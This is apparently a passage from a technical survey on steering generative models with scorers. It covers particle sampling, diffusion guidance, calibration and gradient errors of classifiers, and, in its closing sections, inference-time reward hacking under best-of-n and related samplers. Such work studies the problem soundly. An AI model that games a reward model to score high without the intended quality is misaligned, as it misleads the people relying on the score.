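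Sequential Monte Carlo still needs the normaliser for its weights. To estimate it, the program goes on drawing until a token passes for a second time (the accepted token stays in the list). The estimate is

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1),

where ψ is the total prior probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and n is the number of tokens rejected in both rounds. Suppose there is one valid token with probability 1/4 and one invalid token with probability 3/4. The estimate is then 1, 1/2 or 1/8, with probabilities 1/16, 3/16 and 3/4. None of these values is right, but their average is exactly 1/4. Independent estimates with the right average are enough for sequential Monte Carlo to approach the same distribution, although their noise adds to the variance of the weights.

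The method mostly checks invalid tokens that are each about as likely as all the valid tokens combined, or more likely. There are usually few such tokens. A model that already tends to follow the rule needs few checks, so the method runs faster with better models.

A better proposal also saves work, because fewer particles are needed. Dang and colleagues improve the proposal with a hidden Markov lookahead. They also tested a simpler proposal that drops the hidden Markov model and forbids any token that would make it impossible to end the text validly within the length limit. This simpler proposal is almost as fast as an ordinary mask. Accuracy on database queries was as follows:

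| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Mask with length limit | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Hidden Markov lookahead | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

With eight particles, the length limit alone gives nearly all of the improvement. With four, the lookahead does better but is much slower. For function calls in JSON, four particles with the largest hidden Markov model were more accurate than sixteen with the ordinary mask (70.5 against 69.7 per cent), but that model slowed generation tenfold. If generation time is proportional to the number of particles, the four take more than twice as long as the sixteen.

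### Revising a complete text

Markov chain methods start with a complete text and change it repeatedly. In 2022 this was a way to avoid scoring unfinished text. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, used BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, to propose the changes. Their program hides the token at a random position i in the text x, and BERT proposes a replacement, which gives a new text x′. The program accepts x′ with probability

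min( 1, q(x′)·m(xᵢ | rest) / ( q(x)·m(x′ᵢ | rest) ) ),

where q is the product and m is BERT's probability for a token given the rest of the text. Z appears in both q(x′) and q(x), so it cancels. Over a long enough run, the texts follow the product, with BERT's own rating of fluency in place of a left-to-right model's probability.

Each sentence took 8 to 15 passes over all its positions. A 20-token sentence therefore needs 160 to 300 proposals, and the scorers must rate the whole sentence for each one. Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that this is slower than generating from left to right.

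A chain can also get stuck. In the three-digit example, changing any one digit of 100 breaks the rule, so a sampler that changes one digit at a time never leaves its starting text. With graded scores, the chain can pass through poor texts to reach good ones, but this may take a long time.

### Weighted particles in diffusion models

Guidance at strengths above 1 misses the product, and weights can correct this too. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, start with a batch of noisy images and apply ordinary guidance to each. They then derive the weights that would bring the batch to the right distribution at every noise level. For classifier-free guidance, an image's log-weight grows at the rate

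½σ_t² · w(w − 1) · ‖∇ log p_t(x | c) − ∇ log p_t(x)‖²,

where σ_t is the amount of fresh noise, as before. Guidance already computes both gradients, so the weights need no further runs of the network. At w = 1 the rate is zero, as it should be, since guidance is then exact.

In Bradley and Nakkiran's bell-curve example, the stochastic sampler produces a variance of 0.39 instead of 0.50 at w = 3. The difference between the two gradients is proportional to an output's distance from the centre, so the correction gives outlying outputs more weight. With exact gradients, small steps and enough particles, this restores the missing variance.

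Skreta and colleagues tested the method on the image model SDXL with eight prompts, each asking for two objects in two different colours. On an automatic check of the objects and colours, the images scored 0.27 with the weights and 0.16 with ordinary guidance. But each weighted image came from its own batch of 64, while ordinary guidance generated one image at a time. The strengths also differed, at 5.5 and 7.5, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

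They also multiplied two models' distributions to design molecules that bind to two proteins at once. On 14 pairs of proteins, with the product raised to the power 2, the weights improved the average docking score (a program's estimate of binding, where lower is better) from −8.2 to −8.6 for one protein and from −8.1 to −8.7 for the other. The molecules became less varied, and the share that were both valid and distinct fell from 94 to 88 per cent. The docking program was not used in the steering, so these scores are a partly independent check, though no laboratory measured the binding.

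Each kind of target in this work needs its own derivation, but Mattar and Freedman give a single formula for any smooth combination of several models, with or without a reward. For example, the target might favour outputs that are likely under one model and unlikely under another. Their weights require each model's density at the particle's current position, and tracking that density means computing how fast each velocity field spreads nearby points apart. For large images, programs usually estimate this spread with random probes. They tested the method only on bell curves and small models of handwritten digits, so its behaviour with large image models is still unknown.

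### What goes wrong with few particles

If one particle's log-weight exceeds another's by 5, resampling favours it by 148 to 1. Skreta and colleagues found that the images in a batch were often nearly identical, even when the batch was large. They attribute this to the high variance of the accumulated weights, which is common in high dimensions and especially bad as the images become clean.

To keep more variety, the log-weights were divided by a constant and resampling was limited to part of the process. A batch of 1,024 then produced about 16 distinct images, which scored 1.13 on a measure of human preference, compared with 0.94 for the uncorrected weights and 0.87 for ordinary guidance. But with the smaller weights, the product is no longer the sampler's target distribution, so the higher scores don't measure how close it came to the product.

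Resampling reduces variety even when the weights are equal. If a program draws ten new particles independently from ten old ones, about 35 per cent of the old ones are not copied. After roughly 20 rounds, all ten usually descend from a single ancestor. In text generation, they then share the same opening, because later steps cannot change tokens already written. This makes them a poor substitute for ten separate runs. Loula and colleagues resample only when the weights have become very uneven, while Skreta and colleagues use a scheme that keeps every particle if the weights are equal. Both approaches reduce the loss of variety, but neither helps if one particle has nearly all the weight.

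Particles can also miss the best outputs. If only one draw in a thousand from the proposal has a high score, ten particles contain no such draw 99 per cent of the time. Their weights may then be nearly equal, with no sign that anything was missed.

### Learned value functions for noisy images

An accurate value function would let the sampler drop bad particles before spending much computation on them. For images, samplers usually estimate this value by scoring a single guess at the clean image, which is biased, or by finishing the image several times, which is slow. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) offers a trained alternative, StitchVM. It uses a linear map to connect the early layers of a diffusion model, which can process noisy images, to the later layers of a reward model. A short training run then adapts the combined model. Converting one large reward model for Stable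 Diffusion 3.5 Medium took about 10 hours on a single processor.

During this training, StitchVM learns to predict the clean image's reward from a noisy version by minimizing squared error. It therefore learns the average reward, E[r(x₀) | x], rather than the average of exp(λr(x₀)), which exact steering needs. The paper explains that this makes training more stable and shows that the two approximately agree when rewards are small. In guidance, the difference causes the same kind of error as the one-draw estimate. It matters less in a particle sampler, because the intermediate scores can cancel as they do for text, provided the final weight uses the true reward.

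StitchVM made one guidance method 3.7 times faster and halved its peak memory. It also uses little enough compute to sample several next steps for each particle and keep the best one. This selection does not sample from the product, so some of the improvement in reward may come from stronger steering than the stated strength.

### When no efficient sampler exists

Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no fast general method can sample from certain products. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, assume a diffusion model with exact gradients at every noise level and ask which rewards still allow efficient sampling.

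Linear rewards do. If r(x) = v·x, and noising turns a clean x₀ into √(1 − σ²)·x₀ + σε, the gradient for the noised product is

v/√(1 − σ²) + ∇ log p_σ( x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²) ).

The sampler evaluates the model's gradient at a shifted point and adds a constant. It needs no particles or value function, and its computation grows only polynomially with the dimension and the required accuracy.

A quadratic penalty can make sampling from the product intractable even if the prior is very simple and the penalty depends on only one direction. The proof uses the puzzle of deciding whether you can put a plus or minus sign before each of d whole numbers so that the total is zero. For 1, 2 and 3 you can, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, but no known method solves the puzzle quickly for every long list. Let the prior choose all the signs at random, and let the reward be −(d + 5) times the square of the total. If the puzzle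 has a solution, the product puts at least 200/201 of its probability on solutions, so an efficient sampler for the product would solve the puzzle quickly.

Whether sampling is efficient depends partly on the sign of the quadratic term. Rewards that grow with the square of the distance along a few directions allow efficient sampling, because a random mixture of linear rewards can reproduce them. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of directions, and the general case with many directions is again intractable. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) also uses the linear sampler as a building block for its algorithms.

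These are worst-case results, and many real combinations may be easier than the puzzle. Dandapanthula and Boffi's quadratic penalty, for example, had a simple exact solution because their prior was a single bell curve. The proof also relies on enormous coefficients in the reward, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of those coefficients, though Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely. If the conjecture holds, the results do show that no particle method can work for every prior and reward with a modest number of particles.

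### Exact sampling with a faulty scorer

None of these corrections distinguishes accurate scores from inaccurate ones. If a reward model rates an output one point too high, the exact product at λ = 3 makes that output 20 times too likely relative to correctly rated outputs. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), which uses the method to find failures in safety-critical systems, likewise notes that exponential weights amplify discrepancies in high-scoring regions as the strength increases.

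An approximate sampler may partly hide such a mistake. Suppose the check for "exactly one 1" also wrongly accepts 011. The product then gives each of the four accepted texts probability 1/4. The mask produces 011 with probability 1/8, because it gives half the probability to 100. Replacing the mask with an exact sampler removes the sampler error but doubles the share of wrong texts.

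## What does a miscalibrated scorer do to the output?

Only the ratios between scores affect the combined distribution, so a scorer's errors distort it only when they differ between outputs. Giving the scorer more strength makes the distortion worse. Guided diffusion models also depend on a classifier's gradient, which can be badly wrong even when the classifier's probabilities are nearly right.

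### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of miscalibration, the mismatch between a classifier's scores and the observed frequencies, is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a tester sorts n outputs into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its outputs that have the property:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | share with the property in bin b − average score in bin b |,

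where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b. Suppose a classifier scores 60 texts at 0.9, of which 48 are polite, and 40 texts at 0.2, of which 8 are polite. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

When there are many classes, the standard expected calibration error (ECE) checks only the classifier's top class, comparing the classifier's confidence in that class with how often it is correct. Steering uses the probability of the requested class, which may rank much lower, so the standard ECE can miss errors that affect the product.

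### How the errors reach the product

Let s(x) be the true probability that output x has the property, ŝ(x) the classifier's estimate, and e(x) = ŝ(x)/s(x) the error factor. Write q for the correct product and q̂ for the product with the faulty classifier. Since ŝ = e·s, we have p(x)ŝ(x) = Z·q(x)·e(x). Summing over all outputs gives the new normalising constant, Z·E_q[e], and dividing by it gives

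q̂(x) = q(x) · e(x) / E_q[e].

A miscalibrated scorer multiplies each output's correct probability by the output's error factor e(x), divided by the average error factor under the correct product q. Outputs with above-average factors therefore gain probability and those with below-average factors lose it, while a factor common to all outputs cancels. When the scorer is applied at strength w, e(x)^w replaces e(x), and q is the correct product at that strength. For a reward, the error factor is exp(λ(r̂(x) − r(x))).

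The formula requires s(x) to be positive. If an output certainly lacks the property, the correct product assigns it zero probability, but any positive score leaves it with some probability.

Taking logarithms and averaging gives the distance between the two products:

KL(q‖q̂) = log E_q[e^w] − w · E_q[log e].

For small errors, this is about w²/2 times the variance of log e, consistent with the earlier result for the products of two different rewards.

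### Overconfidence as a veto

A common kind of miscalibration is overconfidence, in which scores lie too close to 0 and 1. We can model it by tripling the log-odds of the classifier's score s, log( s/(1 − s) ). A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 729 to 1, so the new score is 0.9986. A score of 0.5 does not change, and 0.1 falls to 0.0014.

Suppose the prior produces three kinds of text equally often, with true scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The table compares the correct product, the product with the overconfident classifier, and the product with the correct classifier at strength 3.

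| True score | Overconfident score | Correct share | Share with overconfidence | Correct share at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9986 | 0.600 | 0.666 | 0.853 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.146 |
| 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.067 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The ratio between the top two scores barely changes, from 1.8 to 2.0, because no probability can exceed 1. The ratio between the bottom two rises from 5 to 365. Overconfidence therefore mainly suppresses low-scoring outputs and does little to separate good outputs from very good ones, whereas a higher strength does both.

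Users may not mind losing the worst texts. But if the property is rare, all the candidates have low scores, and overconfidence then acts much like a higher strength. For example, the scores of two texts with true scores of 0.05 and 0.01 should differ by a factor of 5, but a scorer that triples the log-odds makes them differ by a factor of 141.

An underconfident scorer has the opposite effect. Dividing its log-odds by three turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.68 and 0.32, and the worst kind of text rises from 7 per cent of the product to 22 per cent.

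### An error about one kind of text

Overconfidence leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, but an error that affects only one kind of output can do more damage. Suppose the prior produces two kinds of text equally often, and each is polite with probability 0.6. The classifier correctly gives the first kind 0.6 but gives the second 0.3, perhaps because the second is in a dialect it handles poorly. A correct classifier would keep the split even at every strength w, but this one makes the odds 2^w to 1 in favour of the first kind.

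| Strength w | Share of the first kind | KL from the correct product (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.07 |

At w = 5, a twofold difference in scores almost eliminates one of two equally polite kinds of text from the output.

The ECE may be small even when the classifier underrates one kind of text. If that kind makes up 2 per cent of the test data and the classifier is right about everything else, the ECE is at most 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. Adjusting the scores afterwards may not help, because a correction that depends only on the score can't raise these texts from 0.3 to 0.6 without also raising texts correctly scored at 0.3.

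Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can make errors of this kind. Suppose it scores two equally common kinds of text at 0.6, when the true probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8. Their average is 0.6, so the classifier is calibrated, and at w = 1 the product gives the two kinds together the correct total weight. At w = 5, the second kind should be 32 times as common as the first, but the product keeps them equal. Their total weight is also too low, because the average of 0.4⁵ and 0.8⁵ is 0.169, while 0.6⁵ is 0.078. Calibration therefore guarantees the correct total weight for a group only at w = 1.

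### Why a good average is not enough

The exact product keeps the prior's proportions among outputs with the same score. A classifier that is calibrated on the prior's outputs is therefore also calibrated on the exact product's outputs, although this guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks.

People often measure a scorer's calibration on human-written text or real photographs instead of the prior's outputs. The texts that score 0.6 may differ between the two collections, so a scorer calibrated on one may be miscalibrated on the other.

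The ECE also weights each bin by its size in the test data, whereas the product can draw most of its outputs from a very small bin. Suppose a classifier correctly scores 99.9 per cent of outputs at 0.1 and scores the remaining 0.1 per cent at 0.99, although only 30 per cent of those have the property. The ECE is 0.0007, which looks excellent. This small group makes up 1 per cent of the product at w = 1, but 99 per cent at w = 5. Most of the product's outputs then have a score of 0.99 and lack the property. Overrated outputs are also concentrated among high scores, so a sampler that favours high scores tends to select them.

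Calibration on complete texts is even weaker evidence of accuracy on prefixes, as in the earlier example where a sampler applied the check for "exactly one 1" to opening digits. If the classifier scores prefixes and the sampler renormalises at every token, the formula for e applies separately at each step, and the errors can build up. Suppose that at each of 20 tokens the correct sampler would choose evenly between two continuations, and the classifier overrates one of them by 10 per cent. A text that takes the overrated continuation every time becomes 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times too likely relative to one that never does.

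Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of two classifiers at each of 250 denoising steps. One was trained on noisy images for guidance, and the other was ResNet, a standard network for recognising ordinary photographs. The specialised classifier had the lower ECE only in the last 50 steps, when the images were nearly clean. At higher noise ResNet did better, even though it wasn't trained on such images. Giving ResNet the diffusion model's current guess at the clean image instead of the noisy one lowered its average ECE from 0.36 to 0.28.

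A half-generated image has no label except the class the user requested, so these measurements use that class as the label, even though the guidance is pushing the image towards it. A low ECE therefore means that the classifier's confidence matches how often it agrees with the request, not necessarily that it gives the right probability for the noisy image.

### Accurate probabilities with bad gradients

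Rejection sampling uses the values of ŝ, while guidance uses the gradient of log ŝ. A small error in ŝ can vary rapidly with the input, so the gradient can be far off even when the values are almost exact.

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, turn this into a counterexample. They take the true probability p(c | x) of class c and multiply it by a ripple in the first coordinate, x₁:

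p̂(c | x) = p(c | x) · (1 + δ sin(n·x₁)).

The probabilities of the other classes change in proportion so that the total stays at 1, and the ripple applies only where p(c | x) is safely below 1. The ripple adds this term to the guidance along x₁:

δ·n·cos(n·x₁) / (1 + δ sin(n·x₁)).

With δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the probabilities are off by at most 10 per cent. The exact product at w = 1 moves by at most about 0.0025 nats, by the formula for e, but the added gradient varies between roughly −10 and 10.

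If δ = 1/n, the classifier converges to the true probability as n grows, but its gradient error stays constant. If δ = 1/√n, the classifier still converges, but its mean squared gradient error grows in proportion to n. Such classifiers exist whenever the true probability is differentiable and some images of the class have uncertain labels.

Sahu and colleagues checked this numerically with 50 coordinates and a true probability of 0.5 + 0.3·tanh(x₁). They measured the classifier's accuracy by its average KL divergence from the true class probabilities, which is the part of the usual cross-entropy training loss that a better classifier can reduce. With δ = 1/n, this divergence fell from about 0.002 at n = 10 to 0.0000002 at n = 1,000, but the mean squared gradient error stayed near 0.343. The squared true gradient never exceeds about 0.44 in this example, so the error was comparable in size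 to the signal. With δ = 1/√n, the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

The theorem is about gradients and does not prove that the finished samples are bad. If the sampler takes small enough steps, rapid pushes in opposite directions can largely cancel. But a practical sampler takes a limited number of steps and may jump over whole ripples at a time.

### A condition that rules out ripples

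Noising an image blurs its distribution, so the true class probabilities change smoothly as the noisy image changes. Sahu and colleagues require the classifier to be about as smooth as the truth. It must have continuous second derivatives, and if every clean image lies within distance R of the origin, it must satisfy

‖∇ log p̂(c | x)‖ ≤ 2aR/b² and |sum of second derivatives of log p̂(c | x)| ≤ 2a²R²/b⁴,

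where a and b are the amounts of clean image and noise, as before. Two further conditions require tighter limits to hold for most noisy images.

Let K be the classifier's average KL divergence at a given noise level, d the number of coordinates and P(c) the share of class c in the data. The mean squared gradient error is then at most

C · √K · (d + logarithmic terms) / ( b² · P(c) ),

where C is a fixed constant. The square root makes progress slow: a bound ten times smaller needs a divergence about a hundred times smaller. Sahu and colleagues prove that no better dependence on K is possible under these conditions. The bound is also weaker for rare classes and for nearly clean images, where b is small.

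Ma and colleagues proved earlier that gradients converge if a smooth estimate converges, but they assumed a density that never comes close to zero. The newer theorem removes that assumption and gives a rate. But it requires K to be at most P(c)²/2, which is 0.0000005 nats for one of a thousand equally common classes. Sahu and colleagues also acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet the conditions that hold for most noisy images.

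The bound also extends to finished samples, where the gradient error adds to the KL divergence by an amount at most proportional to w²/P(c)^w. For a class that makes up a tenth of the data, this factor is 10 at w = 1 and 9,000 at w = 3. When w is above 1, the bound covers only the divergence from ideal guidance. Ideal guidance does not sample exactly from the product distribution either, so the bound does not cover the full distance from the product.

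Two experiments support the role of smoothness. In the first, the data came from two bell curves in 50 dimensions, and the classifier was a smooth model fitted to between 200 and 5,000 examples. Its divergence and gradient error fell together as the number of examples grew. In the second, Sahu and colleagues trained two networks on noisy handwritten digits. The networks differed only in their activation functions, the simple curves applied inside each layer. One network's were smooth and the other's had sharp corners. Their accuracies (0.867 and 0.861) and cross-entropy losses (0.4013 and 0.4018) were almost equal. The smooth network had much smaller gradients, and a separate classifier recognised more of the digits generated with it. This tests whether the digits look right, on a simple data set, and does not measure the distance from the product.

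### Calibration and image quality

Researchers working with larger images usually measure success by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass generated images and real photographs through an image-recognition network, summarise each set by the mean and covariance of the network's internal features, and compute a distance between the summaries. A lower FID is better, and its value depends on the number of images used.

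Ma and colleagues compared FID with calibration on 10,000 images for each classifier.

| Classifier | Average ECE | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 0.51 | 8.27 |
| ResNet | 0.35 | 7.17 |
| ResNet, then the other for the last 50 steps | 0.28 | 6.94 |

Better calibration goes with better FID here, but there are only three classifiers and the ECE figures are inconsistent. The paper gives average ECEs of 0.28, 0.34 and 0.35 in different comparisons for what appears to be the same ResNet set-up, with the same FID of 7.17. Smoothing ResNet's activation functions lowered the ECE from 0.34 to 0.07 and the FID from 7.17 to 6.61, but smoothing should also improve the gradients, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

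Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, trained a classifier with calibration as an explicit goal. They took the specialised classifier for noisy images and fine-tuned it briefly with an extra loss, called Smooth ECE. For each image it equals

√( (confidence − correct)² + β ),

where "correct" is 1 if the classifier's top class is right and 0 if it is wrong, and β is a small constant that keeps the loss differentiable. On 10,000 images, FID improved from 6.15 to 5.94, or about 3 per cent. Precision rose from 0.77 to 0.79 and recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66.

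It is doubtful that better calibration caused this improvement. ECE compares averages within a bin, so individual errors can balance out, whereas Smooth ECE adds up the error for each image, so they cannot. If the top class is right 80 per cent of the time, a confidence of 0.8 gives an average loss of about 0.32, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.20. Minimising this loss therefore pushes the classifier towards overconfidence when it is right more than half the time, and towards underconfidence otherwise. Javid and colleagues combine the loss with cross-entropy, which limits the effect. In a two-class example with 80 per cent accuracy, the combined loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.87. They do not report ECE before and after the fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether calibration improved or worsened. Stronger guidance also tends to produce this combination of higher precision and lower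 recall.

The improvement of 0.21 is small compared with the variation between papers. Ma and colleagues report an FID of 8.27 for guidance with the specialised classifier on 10,000 images, while the FID here is 6.15.

FID doesn't show whether any of these changes brought the samples closer to the product. The diffusion model in these experiments receives the class as an input, so the prior is p(x | c). If that model were perfect, its images would match real photographs without guidance, and a classifier could only make the match worse. But on 50,000 images, guidance with a larger ResNet and all of Ma and colleagues' changes lowered the FID from 5.91 to 2.19, so guidance evidently makes up for flaws in the prior. The exact product would keep some of those flaws, so a sampler could improve its FID by departing from the product.

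### When the gradient vanishes

Write f_i for the classifier's logit for class i. The gradient used in guidance is then

∇ log p̂(c | x) = ∇f_c − Σ p̂(i | x) ∇f_i.

As p̂(c | x) approaches 1, the sum approaches ∇f_c and the guidance disappears. *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation* (2022) treats this as a defect, because the classifier stops contributing detail to the image. It proposes rescaling the gradient according to the entropy of the classifier's prediction, with almost no rescaling at the start of sampling.

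If the goal is exact sampling, vanishing guidance is a defect only when the classifier becomes confident too soon. When the image is certain to belong to the class, the correct gradient is also close to zero, and the prior should determine the remaining detail. Javid and colleagues found that, for the quarter of samples with the highest confidence, the classifier was almost certain of the class for most of the sampling process. They interpret this as overconfidence, but their diffusion model also receives the class from the start, so some of that confidence may be justified.

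Ma and colleagues keep the guidance alive by replacing log p̂(c | x) with

f_c − log Σ exp(f_i / 2).

With two classes and logits of 6 and 0, the classifier's probability is 0.9975. The ordinary log-probability rises by only 0.0025 per unit of f_c, while the new expression rises by 0.52. The sampler therefore keeps increasing the logit even when the classifier is already nearly certain of the class. Using the new expression lowered the FID from 6.20 to 5.27, a bigger improvement than smoothing gave. However, the new expression is not the logarithm of a probability, so following its gradient no longer applies Bayes' rule, even at w = 1. In effect, it adds a reward for images with large logits.

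Javid and colleagues add a different term, which penalises divergence between the classifier's prediction and a fixed target. The target spreads 90 per cent of its probability evenly over all the classes and puts the other 10 per cent on the requested one. With a thousand classes, the target gives the requested class a probability of about 0.10, so the term favours images about which the classifier is unsure. At a low weight, the version based on KL divergence improved FID from 5.34 to 5.12 on 10,000 images. On 50,000 images, a related version gave the best FID, 2.13, compared with 2.19 for Ma and colleagues' method. The improvement depended on the settings, which Javid and colleagues chose by FID. Of the six combinations they tried for the KL version, two gave a worse FID than no penalty.

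## What happens when sampling finds the scorer's mistakes?

A model trained against a scorer can learn to produce outputs that score high without having the property the user wants. Practitioners call this gaming the scorer, or reward hacking. A steered prior has not been trained this way, but sampling can still game the scorer, because any procedure that favours high-scoring outputs also favours outputs whose scores are too high.

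### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a program picks the highest-scoring output, the score is usually an overestimate, just as the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's value. The score is r̂(x) = r(x) + e(x), where r is the true reward and e is the scorer's error. A very high score can come from a high true reward, a large positive error or both, so the top-scoring outputs have above-average errors.

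Suppose r and e are independent across the prior's outputs and both follow bell curves. The expected true reward at a given score, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive, is then

E[r | r̂] = E[r] + (r̂ − E[r̂]) · Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e)).

If true quality and the scorer's error have equal variances, half of any advantage in score is real, on average. When both variances are 1, the top-scoring of 100 draws scores about 3.5 above the average, but its quality is only about 1.8 above the average. With a perfect scorer, the selected output's quality would be about 2.5 above the average.

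If the scorer's error e is independent of the true reward r, the true reward has the same distribution under the exact product as it would with a correct scorer. This is because the product's weight is exp(λr) · exp(λe), and the second factor has the same average at every level of r. The errors only move the product further from the prior. In the bell-curve example at λ = 2, it is 4 nats away instead of 2.

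Stronger selection never makes the outputs worse if the scorer's errors are independent and bell-shaped. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, and they infer that some of the errors are of another kind. For example, the scorer may badly overrate a rare type of output.

### A one-in-a-million mistake

Suppose every output deserves a reward of 0 and gets it, except for a garbled type that the scorer rates at 20. The prior produces this type once in a million draws. Its share of the product is

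10⁻⁶ · e^(20λ) / (10⁻⁶ · e^(20λ) + 1 − 10⁻⁶).

Best-of-n draws n samples from the prior and keeps the one with the highest score. The last column of the table gives the n at which it would return the garbled type equally often.

| Strength λ | Garbled share of the product | KL from the prior (nats) | Draws for the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2 | 22,000 |
| 0.6 | 14% | 1.5 | 150,000 |
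| 0.69 | 50% | 6.2 | 690,000 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 12.1 | 2,300,000 |

The share of garbled outputs rises abruptly with λ. At λ = 0.4 it is only 0.3 per cent, so a tester could read a hundred outputs without seeing a garbled one, but at λ = 0.8 nine outputs in ten are garbled. Testing the scorer beforehand would probably not reveal the problem either, because a test set of 10,000 outputs from the prior has only a 1 per cent chance of containing a garbled one, and the scorer's mean squared error over the prior is just 0.0004.

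Best-of-n is much slower to find the mistake. It can only return something it has drawn, and n draws contain an output x on average n·p(x) times, so it can't raise any output's probability more than n-fold. With 1,000 draws, the garbled share stays below 0.1 per cent however large the scorer's error is. The same limit applies to importance sampling with the prior as its proposal. For a mistake this rare, a sampler that approximates the product poorly may be safer than an exact one.

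### Best-of-n and its variants

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. Suppose no two outputs have the same score, and let u be an output's percentile in the prior's ranking, from 0 to 1. Draws from the prior have uniform percentiles, and the highest of n has density n·u^(n−1). Its divergence from the prior is therefore

KL = E[ log( n·u^(n−1) ) ] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u under this density is −1/n. That comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Ties make the divergence smaller.

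Soft best-of-n also draws n outputs, but it picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr̂). At λ = 0 it returns an ordinary draw from the prior, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. For a fixed λ it is importance sampling from the prior, so its output distribution approaches the product as n increases.

Khalaf and colleagues add best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of draws random. The program takes a count from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, draws that many outputs and keeps the best. The percentile of the result has density

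(1 + μu) · e^(μ(u − 1)).

If the reward is the percentile itself, this is very close to the product. When both have the same average reward, their divergences from the prior differ by at most 0.007 nats. A user can therefore approximate the product at any strength by changing μ, without computing a normalising constant.

However, using percentiles in the product instead of the original scores limits the effect of such an error. The garbled type's score of 20 becomes a percentile close to 1, so its advantage over any other output is at most 1. At λ = 20, the percentile product makes the garbled type about 20 times as likely as it is under the prior, which gives it a share of 0.002 per cent. Ranking discards the size of an error, along with any real information about how much better one output is than another.

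### How true quality rises and falls

True quality is a property that the scorer only approximates, so the earlier formula for unscored properties applies to it. Under the exact product with score r̂,

dE_λ[r]/dλ = Cov_λ(r, r̂).

Giving the scorer more weight improves average quality as long as score and quality have positive covariance among the outputs that the product of model and scorer currently favours. A scorer can rank ordinary outputs well but the best few per cent badly. The covariance then starts out positive and becomes negative as the scorer's weight increases.

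Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this pattern in 2022. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected responses with the small scorers and rated them with the gold one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the prior, the gain in gold reward under best-of-n fitted

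d · (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that value the selected responses are no better than the prior's. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning the fit was d(α − β log d), and the same change in quality took a much larger divergence, so a safe KL for one method says little about another.

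Larger scorers and scorers trained on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, though scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger prior gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Khalaf and colleagues give an example that can be solved exactly. The score is the percentile u, and the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. The true reward rises until the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the 100th.

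| n | Average score | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 3.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 5.91 |

The score rises with each row of the table, but by n = 1,000 the true reward is well below that of a single unselected draw.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as selection becomes stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem covers best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and the exact product for percentiles. It requires that stronger selection always shifts probability towards higher scores, and that the rate at which an output gains or loses log-probability increases with its score. The true reward need only be bounded.

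That last condition is too weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 for percentiles from 0.5 to 0.9 and again above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds if the true reward has a single peak as a function of the percentile, which may be true of many scorers.

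HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues build on the theorem, looks for the turning point. It needs a sample of outputs with both the ordinary score and a trustworthy rating, perhaps from a stronger model too slow for everyday use. It converts the scores to percentiles and solves

∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

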